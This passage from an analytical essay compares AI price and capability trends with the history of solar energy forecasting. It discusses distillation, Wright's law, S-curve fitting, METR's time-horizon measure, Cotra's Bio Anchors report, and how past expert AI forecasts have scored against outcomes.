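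A one-off fall in profit margins can look like part of a trend. Suppose 80% of a price is profit and competition removes all of it over three years. This alone reduces the price fivefold over the three years, or about 1.7-fold a year. If the price fell fivefold a year in total during that period, the decline will slow to about 2.9-fold a year once the profit is gone, even if technical progress continues at the same pace.

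Comparing open-weight models with all models gives some idea of how much competition has contributed to falling prices. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of answering the science questions fell 5.3-fold a year across all models and 4.6-fold across open-weight ones. For competition mathematics, it fell 11.7-fold and 4.7-fold. The intervals around these estimates overlap heavily, so competition may have contributed very little, or it may have more than doubled the yearly decline in mathematics.

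The long-run forecast depends mostly on algorithms, which have a shorter record than chips. If only chips improved, at Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year, the $1,000 job would cost about $136 after five years. It would cost about 49 cents if prices fell 4.6-fold a year, as they did for open-weight models on the science questions. That rate includes improvements in both chips and algorithms.

### Cheap models depend on expensive ones

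*Position* (2026) gives a rough illustration in which distillation cuts the energy used per token by a factor of 10 to 35, with some loss of ability. Developers can repeat the saving, but each time they need a better large model to copy, and someone has to pay to train it.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) works out how much a user with a fixed budget gains from cheaper computing. If running a model becomes ten times cheaper, the user can afford to run one ten times as large. Under the usual rules for training, a model of that size takes 100 times as much computation to train, so users on small budgets catch up quickly. Once they can afford to run the largest model in existence, cheaper computing still lowers their bill, but their results improve only when someone trains a better model.

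The fall in solar prices, unlike the fall in AI prices, didn't depend on a separate group of companies building ever more expensive products. If spending on the largest AI models stopped growing, the price of existing abilities would probably keep falling for some time, because chips and software would still improve. But fewer new abilities would appear, and prices fall fastest for new abilities, so the average decline would slow.

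Distillation can also weaken the incentive to invest in large models. According to *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026), a small company that copies a leading model saves on data and can charge less than the developer it copied. The major developers now forbid this and are working on technical defences. In the paper's economic model, a large enough penalty would stop the copying completely if developers could detect it reliably. Prices might fall more slowly whether or not bans work, since effective bans would keep cheap copies off the market and unchecked copying would make the next large model less profitable. Bans would not end distillation, because developers could still make small versions of their own models.

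### Wright's law for tokens

To apply Wright's law to AI, a forecaster has to choose a unit of production. Downing counted computing power when he applied the law to chips. For model use, the obvious unit is the token, but companies don't publish long records of how many tokens they have processed and what each one cost them. There appears to be no published test of Wright's law on tokens comparable to the backtests for solar power.

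Tokens are also a poor unit for measuring experience. A token from a 2026 model is worth more than one from a 2021 model, and agents that repeatedly send the same stored text add to the count without adding much experience. Processing more tokens helps engineers learn to run chips efficiently, and revenue from a large market funds research, but neither directly produces a better training method.

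Research effort may be more sensible to count, and Tadepalli's estimates amount to an experience curve of this kind. Tadepalli estimates that algorithmic efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. On those figures, each doubling of cumulative research effort cut the computation needed for a fixed task by about 52%. The 95% interval is wide, from 27% to 83%, mainly because published estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of ten. Counting staff also leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments.

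Models that predict prices from tokens, chips, research staff or elapsed time would all fit a few years of steadily falling prices about equally well, but they give very different forecasts once growth slows.

Suppose AI companies stopped hiring researchers but kept the ones they have. Under the generalised Moore's law, efficiency would still grow 2.5-fold a year and reach about 100 times its present level after five years. Under the experience curve, growth would slow because each year's work would add a smaller percentage to the work already done. Efficiency would improve 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.2-fold in the fifth, or about 6-fold over the five years. A hiring freeze is an extreme case, and AI systems that do research could make up for missing staff. But a workforce cannot more than double every year for long, so the two laws will eventually give different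 forecasts.

Wright's law also provides the best argument for trusting a short AI record. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* repeats the common advice to use data covering at least three doublings of capacity. Solar energy, growing at 44% a year, needed nearly six years for that. If cumulative token use grew tenfold a year, it would pass three doublings in under 11 months and reach about ten in three years. If experience matters more than time, the AI record is more informative than its length in years suggests. But all ten doublings would fall within a single investment boom, so the record could not show what happens to prices outside one.

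### Spotting the bend in an S-curve

A Wright's law forecast needs a forecast of production, and the use of a new technology usually follows an S-curve that levels off at some ceiling. On the simplest version, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached:

growth rate = k × (1 − current level / ceiling)

At 5% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 95% of what it was at the start, and at 30% of the ceiling it is still 70%. Ordinary year-to-year variation can easily hide a slowdown this small, so the early data contain very little information about where the ceiling is.

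Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, simulated 10,000 S-curves with a known ceiling, added noise, and fitted new curves to the early part of each. With only the first 5% of the rise visible, the median estimate of the ceiling was 40% of the true value. The estimated midpoint, where growth starts to level off, was seven years away when it was really ten. This bias lasted until 30–40% of the curve was visible. With a more common fitting method, the median was closer to the true ceiling, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times it.

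The simulations help explain why people who fit plateaus to young technologies so often put them too early, and Wagenvoort names AI adoption as a case where the same bias applies. This gives some support to people who extend the trend, but if early data contain almost no information about the ceiling, a failed plateau forecast is not evidence that the real plateau is far away.

Knowledge of other technologies can narrow the range of a forecast. Wagenvoort and his co-authors combined the early data for solar power with the growth histories of 120 technologies, a method that gave well-calibrated forecasts in backtests. Their median forecast for solar energy in 2050 is about 80 petawatt-hours a year, but the 90% range still runs from 13 to 470, a 36-fold difference.

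A slowdown in AI prices would be hard to recognise for similar reasons. Suppose the yearly decline slowed from 5-fold to 2.2-fold, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale. With a K of 0.5 and three years of earlier data, a forecaster would need about three more years before the change reached two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. By then, the price would be about 11 times what the old trend had predicted. Recognising the slowdown would take longer if good and bad years came in runs.

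## From falling prices to new capabilities

A price trend can only follow something that is already for sale, so every series of AI prices at a fixed benchmark score starts when a model first reached that score. The solar record tests only forecasts of when an existing product will become affordable, so it doesn't test forecasts of when an AI system will first have a new capability.

### Grid parity and capability thresholds

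Solar forecasters did have to predict one threshold, grid parity, which is the point at which electricity from a solar system costs no more than electricity from the grid. Most households need a subsidy to make panels worth buying until that point, after which panels save them money. A smooth fall in cost can therefore cause a sudden rise in demand.

However, a forecaster could look up nearly everything needed to predict when solar would reach grid parity. Suppose home solar power costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and gets 10% cheaper each year, while grid power stays at 12 cents. Solar reaches parity in about five years, or about ten if its cost falls by only 5% a year. A forecaster who gets the rate wrong will miss the date by years, but still knows the target price and can track how far solar is from it.

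Grid parity also comes at different times in different places. Where grid power costs 6 cents, the same solar system takes more than 11 years to reach parity if its cost falls 10% a year. Sunny places with expensive electricity, such as Hawaii, reach parity long before cloudy places with cheap electricity, so world demand grows fairly gradually even though each household has a single cut-off price.

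A solar panel works just as well before grid parity as after it, but an AI system that crosses a capability threshold goes from being of little use for a task to being very useful. Forecasters often don't know where the threshold is, or even what unit to measure it in. Different tasks have different thresholds, which spreads out the effects of better AI much as differences in local electricity prices spread out grid parity. But a company can offer a new model to all its customers on the same day, so AI can become useful for a task to many of them at once.

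### A threshold crossed at a constant price

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a model has to get every one right. An attempt costs $5, and the buyer finds out for free whether it worked and keeps trying until one does. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance that an attempt succeeds = p^100

cost per success = $5 ÷ p^100

A person would do the same job for $500. The table also shows what happens if checking an attempt costs $20, or if the buyer can check each step for free and repeat only the steps that fail.

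| Reliability per step | Whole task succeeds | Cost per success, free check | Cost with a $20 check | Cost with free checks at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | $845 | $4,220 | $5.26 |
| 99% | 37% | $14 | $68 | $5.05 |
| 99.9% | 90% | $5.50 | $28 | $5.01 |

If checking is free, the model costs more than the person at 95% reliability and far less at 99%. The price per attempt stays the same, so an index of AI prices not adjusted for quality would show no change. The two costs are equal at 95.5% reliability, so a model at 95% needs to improve by only half a percentage point to match the person's cost.

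A lower price could also have let the model beat the person. At 95% reliability, the model wins once an attempt costs less than $2.96. At 90%, an attempt would have to cost 1.3 cents, a 376-fold fall that would take less than four years if prices fell fivefold a year. When checking is free, buyers can make up for a model's unreliability by trying many times, so price trends give some indication of when AI will become useful.

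That stops being true when checking costs money. If each check costs $20, a buyer using the 95% model would spend about $3,400 on checking for each success even if the model were free, so no fall in AI prices would make it competitive with the person. If nobody can detect failures, a buyer using the 99% model accepts a faulty result 63% of the time.

Paying for another attempt also helps less if the same tasks fail every time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports results for an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

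Other changes to the assumptions make the threshold less sharp. A buyer who can check every step pays almost the same whether the model is 95% or 99.9% reliable. A 95% reliable model that corrects half of its own mistakes is effectively 97.5% reliable, which cuts the cost per success from $845 to $63. Thresholds are sharpest for long tasks in which one mistake ruins the result and nobody can find it cheaply.

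### Measuring capability in hours of human work

The same arithmetic suggests a way to turn sudden changes in usefulness into a smooth trend. A model that is 99% reliable at each step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and raising its reliability to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the feasible task ten times longer, so the length of the tasks a model can finish may grow steadily while its usefulness for any particular task jumps.

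METR's time horizon, the leading attempt at a unit of this kind, measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person. METR hires professionals to do self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task, usually six times, and a program scores the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the curve that METR fits to each model's results:

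log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which is 2^(α/β).

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time human professionals need for a task, and agents usually finish several times faster. Even so, the model may not be able to replace two hours of an employee's day. METR's professionals know nothing about a task beforehand, so it compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knew the project would often need less time.

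When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and put the doubling time for models since 2023 at about 4.3 months, or growth of sevenfold a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time was 3.6 months by November, or growth of tenfold a year.

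| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reported November 2026 | About a working week |

The figures for the two Claude models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR. Cotra calculates that the pace from 2019 to 2025 pointed to a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. A working week is about twice that, so the long-run trend underpredicted progress, as it did for most of the energy technologies Meng and colleagues tested.

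A trend fitted to a shorter period would have done better. Starting from five hours in November 2025, a doubling time of seven months gives 16 hours a year later, and one of 4.3 months gives 35. A forecaster who follows the advice to trust the trend still has to choose between these doubling times, and the faster one was based on less than three years of models.

### Can the time horizon be extrapolated?

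*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tries four curves and finds that they fit the data about equally well. The average estimate for when models reach a one-month horizon is September 2028 with steady exponential growth and November 2027 with a simple form of accelerating growth. For a 125-year horizon, the two dates are July 2032 and December 2029. A third curve gives dates in between, and the fourth flattens so early that it almost never reaches one month.

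METR defends the exponential because it fit data on models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that rises to infinity by a finite date. METR rejects curves that level off because it has seen no slowdown, and because tiny changes in the data would hugely change the estimated ceiling. These are good reasons not to publish a ceiling, but Wagenvoort's simulations of S-curves show that neither is evidence that the ceiling is far away. A single exponential has also already underpredicted progress once, when the doubling time fell from seven months to about four.

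METR has also been running out of tasks that are hard enough. METR (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. When METR tested Opus 4.6, the suite had 19 tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

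Choices that once hardly mattered also became important. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by as much as 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. This addresses the shortage of long tasks, but measuring a task that takes weeks means paying several professionals for weeks of work. METR already relies on estimates of human completion time for 29% of its older tasks, and a statistician who works with METR says that only about 5 of the 30 longest had measured times. The statistician also recalls hearing that, for tasks with both an estimate and a measurement, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

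Errors in the measured human task times have little effect on the estimated growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them all by a factor of 2.3, but at a doubling time of 3.6 months, that changes the date of a given horizon by only about four months. One untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. Their times would then understate how long those tasks take, and the horizon would be growing faster than it seems.

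Tasks of equal length can also differ a lot in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rose from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But if multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty, there may be other ranges where difficulty barely rises or rises sharply among the longer tasks, where the data are thinnest.

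Differences in task difficulty matter even more to buyers who need reliability. If a model made mistakes at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or about 97 minutes for Opus 4.5. METR's figure, apparently for the same model, was 42 minutes, which suggests that failures cluster in certain tasks. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that even METR's 80% figures are about ten times too high, because hard tasks pull down the average success rate at any given length. METR researchers replied in the comments that their curve already accounts for much of that effect. The statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. They suspected that the disagreement came from tasks whose human completion times were guessed.

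This dispute changes what a buyer should expect from today's models more than it changes the forecast. Switching from one definition of the 80% horizon to the other delays the forecast dates by 10 to 20 months. For a job where mistakes are expensive, a buyer often wants a 99% horizon, but METR doesn't publish one because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks would strongly affect the result.

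A more basic objection is that the time a task takes may not measure its difficulty. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* points out that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, yet nobody would call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Defenders of the trend reply that it is an observed regularity and doesn't need a theory of difficulty. Wright's law has the same defence, which is fair for software tasks like METR's. But the defence has more support for Wright's law, which has been backtested on dozens of technologies, whereas the time horizon is one series.

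Cotra raises a different problem with very long tasks. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a year-long software project usually consists of many shorter jobs. If agents that can do 80-hour tasks could also manage each other, they might complete projects of almost any size, and a longer horizon would mean little. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough could itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed instead measuring how long a large team would need.

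Even with a perfect trend line, forecasters would still need to know what horizon a given achievement requires. METR once suggested that AI might need a horizon of tens of hours to automate much of AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used 125 years as a possible requirement for fully automating programming. At 2,000 working hours a year, 125 years is 12.6 doublings from a horizon of one 40-hour week, which would take nearly four years at the current pace and more than seven at the original one. Models have now reached horizons of tens of hours, but OpenAI still describes people as central to developing AI.

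### Schrittwieser's forecasts for 2026

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, extended these trends in a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of that year.

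Schrittwieser's eight-hour prediction came true early. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and at the original pace the 1.8 doublings from there to eight hours would have taken until about the end of August 2026. Schrittwieser's date was slightly earlier than that. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February on METR's central estimate, although the bottom of its range was 5.3 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week, which leaves little doubt that models have now passed eight hours. His wording overstated what the measure shows, though, since a model with an eight-hour horizon still fails about half the time on tasks of that length.

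He based the prediction about experts on GDPval, an OpenAI test in which professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the expert in about 71% of comparisons. On that test, his prediction came true a year early. But each GDPval task comes with the background material and requires only one finished piece of work, so a model can match experts on the test without being able to do their jobs.

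These are good results for extrapolation, although two predictions over little more than a year are too few to establish a track record. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January 2026 update, predicted that the trend would slow, and it has done worse so far. It expected the pace to fall below about tenfold a year in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly increasing the share of their computation that went to reinforcement learning, and that share can't keep growing once it is large. By November the pace was still about tenfold a year. The explanation is reasonable and the forecast still has until the end of 2027, but planning on a slowdown in 2026 would have been a mistake.

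### Bio Anchors

In 2020, Cotra tried to forecast when developers would be able to afford enough computation to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Her report, known as Bio Anchors, combined a cost trend with an estimate of the computation required. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her assumptions with later data.

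The calculation adjusts the amount of computation for better algorithms and calls the result effective computation:

growth in effective computation = growth in computation used × algorithmic progress

years to the threshold = log(computation needed ÷ computation used now) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Growth in computation depends on how much developers spend and how much computation a dollar buys. Cotra forecast both fairly well, years before the boom in data centres. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year. Epoch AI later estimated it at about 200%.

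| Yearly growth | Bio Anchors | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective computation | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Time to grow a trillionfold | 22 years | 12 years |

The last row assumes constant growth, and a trillionfold increase is roughly what the forecast required from GPT-3, the leading model of 2020. The difference in growth is the main reason the report's central date, in the 2050s, now looks too late. When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of the model, its estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

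Cotra's main source for algorithmic progress was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, or progress of about 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but not at general intelligence. She said she had done very little research on this number and that readers might want to change it. If she had kept the 68% and changed nothing else, the trillionfold growth would have taken 18 years instead of 22. So more than a third of the error came from adjusting a trend downwards by judgement, much as energy modellers did with their cost floors.

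The rest came from choosing the wrong trend. Efficiency improves slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the gains, and matching a 2012 image program was an easy task by 2019. Measured rates vary so much from task to task that the 200% figure is uncertain.

Cotra had no trend from which to estimate the threshold, so she made several guesses based on biology. Some started from the computing power of the human brain and varied how far ahead the AI would have to plan, and another counted all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. She then took a weighted average. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that the extreme guesses roughly cancelled out, so keeping only the most plausible one would hardly change the result, but it leaves open whether this was due to good method or luck.

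The faster growth is, the less a wrong guess about the threshold changes AGI's forecast arrival date. If AGI needs 1,000 times more computation than Cotra assumed, it arrives about five years later at 3.6-fold growth a year and about three years later at 10.7-fold. Nobody yet knows how far off her guess was, because no one has built an AI that everyone agrees is an AGI. The data since 2020 show only how fast developers are approaching the threshold.

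Her critics were right about different things. The blogger Nostalgebraist warned that an elaborate model could depend on one or two weakly supported numbers, although he thought the main one was the falling price of hardware. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities that should have had ranges. The model put the chance of AGI arriving as early as many people now expect at less than 10%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, distrusted the whole method and expected a new approach to overtake it. No such approach has appeared, but he also argued that AGI would come before 2050 even without one, and most current forecasts also put AGI before 2050.

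### Checkable and open-ended tasks

A program can score the results of most of METR's tasks, but much valuable work can't be scored this way. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* argues that this biases the measure. When people can specify in advance exactly what counts as a solution, the problem is usually closer to what they already know. Developers can also train models on anything they can score. Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to use for choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

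Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But if they are right about the gap, a benchmark trend shows how soon AI will master work that a computer can check and is a much weaker guide to its progress on other work.

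METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's researchers found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they had improved at designing tests, with newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 graded "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

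OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measured how the company's agents perform in its own research, shows a similar gap. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. A success rate of 46% suggests a 50% horizon of very roughly three hours, compared with about 40 hours for leading models on METR's tasks.

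If that gap stays the same size, real research work would trail METR's tasks by only a little over a year at the current pace, since going from 3 hours to 40 takes 3.7 doublings. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is widening. He compares 80% horizons and finds that estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure for matching models, and 41 times longer than Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implied.

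A widening gap would be a serious problem for anyone extrapolating METR's trend to ordinary work. But four months is a very short period, and Naam inferred the METR figures from a general index of AI ability instead of measuring them. Some of the tasks employees gave to agents may also have been impossible, which would limit the success rate however good the models became. Cotra's experience with Bio Anchors is another reason for caution, because she too thought narrow tests would exaggerate progress, and allowing for that made her forecast worse.

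Better data on open-ended work may not settle the question soon. METR's Matt Putz expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify. People have to judge each result, which is slow, and their grades have no unit of measurement. A forecaster can see that "borderline above the bar" is better than "clearly below the bar", but can't calculate from those two grades when a model will be well above the bar.

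## Whether AI experts have underpredicted as energy experts did

When forecasters have no trend line to extend, they usually ask experts in the field. The fourth premise of the argument from clean energy is that AI experts are too cautious, as energy experts were about solar power. The target dates for several sets of AI forecasts have now passed. On the whole, the specialists' forecasts were too low, but by less than those of the energy models, and some well-known forecasters' predictions were too high.

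### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in AI, climate or other fields, and the rest were superforecasters, who had done unusually well in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that have answers so far. Four of those questions concerned AI test results, and the table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

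| Result | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Forecasters who are unsure spread their probability over many outcomes, so a low probability for something that happened is not always a mistake. The specialists' 43.5% for QuALITY, for example, is hardly a miss. The Olympiad forecasts are harder to defend, because AI systems reached gold level in July 2025 and the superforecasters had given that about a 1-in-43 chance.

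The four results are also closely related, because language models improved faster than most people expected in 2022 and this raised all four scores. The table is therefore weaker evidence of habitual underprediction than four independent misses would be.

In the same tournament, forecasters erred in the other direction on clean energy, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the specialists 60 times as much.

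The specialists were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Similarly, *Past speculations of the future* cites German and Austrian technology surveys from the 1990s in which people who rated themselves most knowledgeable were also the most optimistic. Experts do not seem to be overly cautious in general, and nobody can correct for excessive caution without first knowing whether the technology will advance faster than people expect.

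### Forecasts of progress in 2025

In a later survey, AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly its own readers, to predict AI progress during 2025. Many had only a few years' experience in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were much more bullish than AI specialists in general. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
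|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI considers the forecasts close on every benchmark except Cybench. That assessment is a little generous for OSWorld, where the final result was almost 13 points above the median forecast. Still, two forecasts were nearly exact and one was too high, so they were not consistently too cautious, as all 2,905 solar projections were.

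Respondents gave two main reasons for their low Cybench forecasts. Some cited the difficulty of the tasks without looking at how fast scores had been rising. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because the scores would attract scrutiny.

Forecasters made their largest error on revenue. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by December 2025, and it was $30.4 billion. But forecasters overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

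Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts for the next year than the others, but were no more accurate. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, overestimated most of the benchmarks and forecast revenue of about $17 billion.

### Forecasts scored in 2026

Cotra made new predictions on 14 January 2026. The long-run trend implied a 50% time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent progress might have been faster than the long-run trend, she set her median at 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40.

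Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called her forecasts much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. By November the leading model's horizon was about 40 hours, or a working week. Her January median was too low, but the result was at the edge of her range. Her February guess, which she made in response to one surprising model, looks too high so far, since even at the current pace another month would add only about 20%.

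The AI Futures Project has overpredicted the pace of AI progress. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research within about two years. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, so developments that the scenario placed a year away were taking about 18 months. For example, the scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the scenario.

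An August regrading, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. Some of that increase may have come about because the group dropped its old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, since progress on SWE-bench had been among the slowest. The group grades its own work but publishes the individual predictions.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, has a longer record. Of 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. The failed predictions were not consistently too cautious. Most were wrong about timing. In 2023, for instance, the report predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, which was too early. It also wrongly predicted that investment in humanoid robots would fade.

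### Forecasts that were too bold

AI also has a long history of confident predictions that failed. Arthur D. Little's *Take off or trough?* cites a 1970 prediction by Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, that a machine would have the general intelligence of a human being within three to eight years. In 2016, Ford, General Motors and Volkswagen said driverless cars would be available by 2020.

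Three more recent predictions had also not come true by January 2026. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026), Elon Musk expected chatbots to become smarter than humans in 2025, Sam Altman expected fully autonomous AI workers that year, and Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of all code by the end of the year.

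*Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, can also be checked against two years of data. It extended trends in computation and algorithms to predict AGI by 2027, a prediction that is still open. A scorecard also called *Situational Awareness* (2026) finds AI revenue well behind his figure of about $100 billion a year. The most generous estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion. So within two years of each other, one set of forecasters was far too low on AI revenue and Aschenbrenner, who relied on trends, was too high.

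Company leaders are a poor sample of experts because bold predictions help them raise money and hire people. Several of these predictions were also about how people would use AI, not just what it could do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because its abilities can grow faster than people put them to use. He says driverless cars may become capable quickly but still have to spread one city and one regulation at a time. Energy experts underestimated both the cost decline and the deployment of solar power, but someone forecasting AI could underestimate what models can do and overestimate how soon people will use them.

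### Would a trend have beaten the experts?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared its tournament participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

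This resembles what Meng and colleagues found for energy costs, but it is much weaker evidence about AI. The comparison pools all 38 questions, many of which were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts little change does well on those questions but would have done badly on the AI benchmarks.

There appears to be no published test of AI experts that matches the one by Meng and colleagues. It would need the following:

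- specialists' ranges for a numerical AI outcome, recorded on a known date
- a statistical rule, chosen in advance and fitted only to data from before that date
- a score for both, covering how close the central forecast was and how often the range contained the result
- several starting dates, and outcomes that do not all depend on the same advance

Many of the expert forecasts needed for the comparison already exist. The tournament recorded forecasts in 2022, and the institute has surveyed its panel of AI specialists and superforecasters regularly since June 2025. Trend forecasts are harder to produce. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so a forecaster can't extend the trend indefinitely, as one can with a falling cost, and the most useful benchmarks are often too new to have much history. Epoch AI also notes that scores on the benchmarks in the 2025 survey tend to rise together, so each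 additional benchmark adds less evidence than it seems to.

SWE-bench Verified shows why the choice of rule matters. Shortly after the survey opened, OpenAI announced a model that scored 71.7%. Some forecasters predicted about 90% because benchmark scores, they argued, usually approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. This kind of trend reasoning, based on the shape of earlier curves, produced a forecast that was too high.

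### Ignoring a trend and missing a break

A forecast can be too low because the forecaster expected less than the trend, or because progress became faster than the trend. Only the first mistake supports the advice to trust the trend over the experts. Where there is a trend to compare with, a simple identity separates the two:

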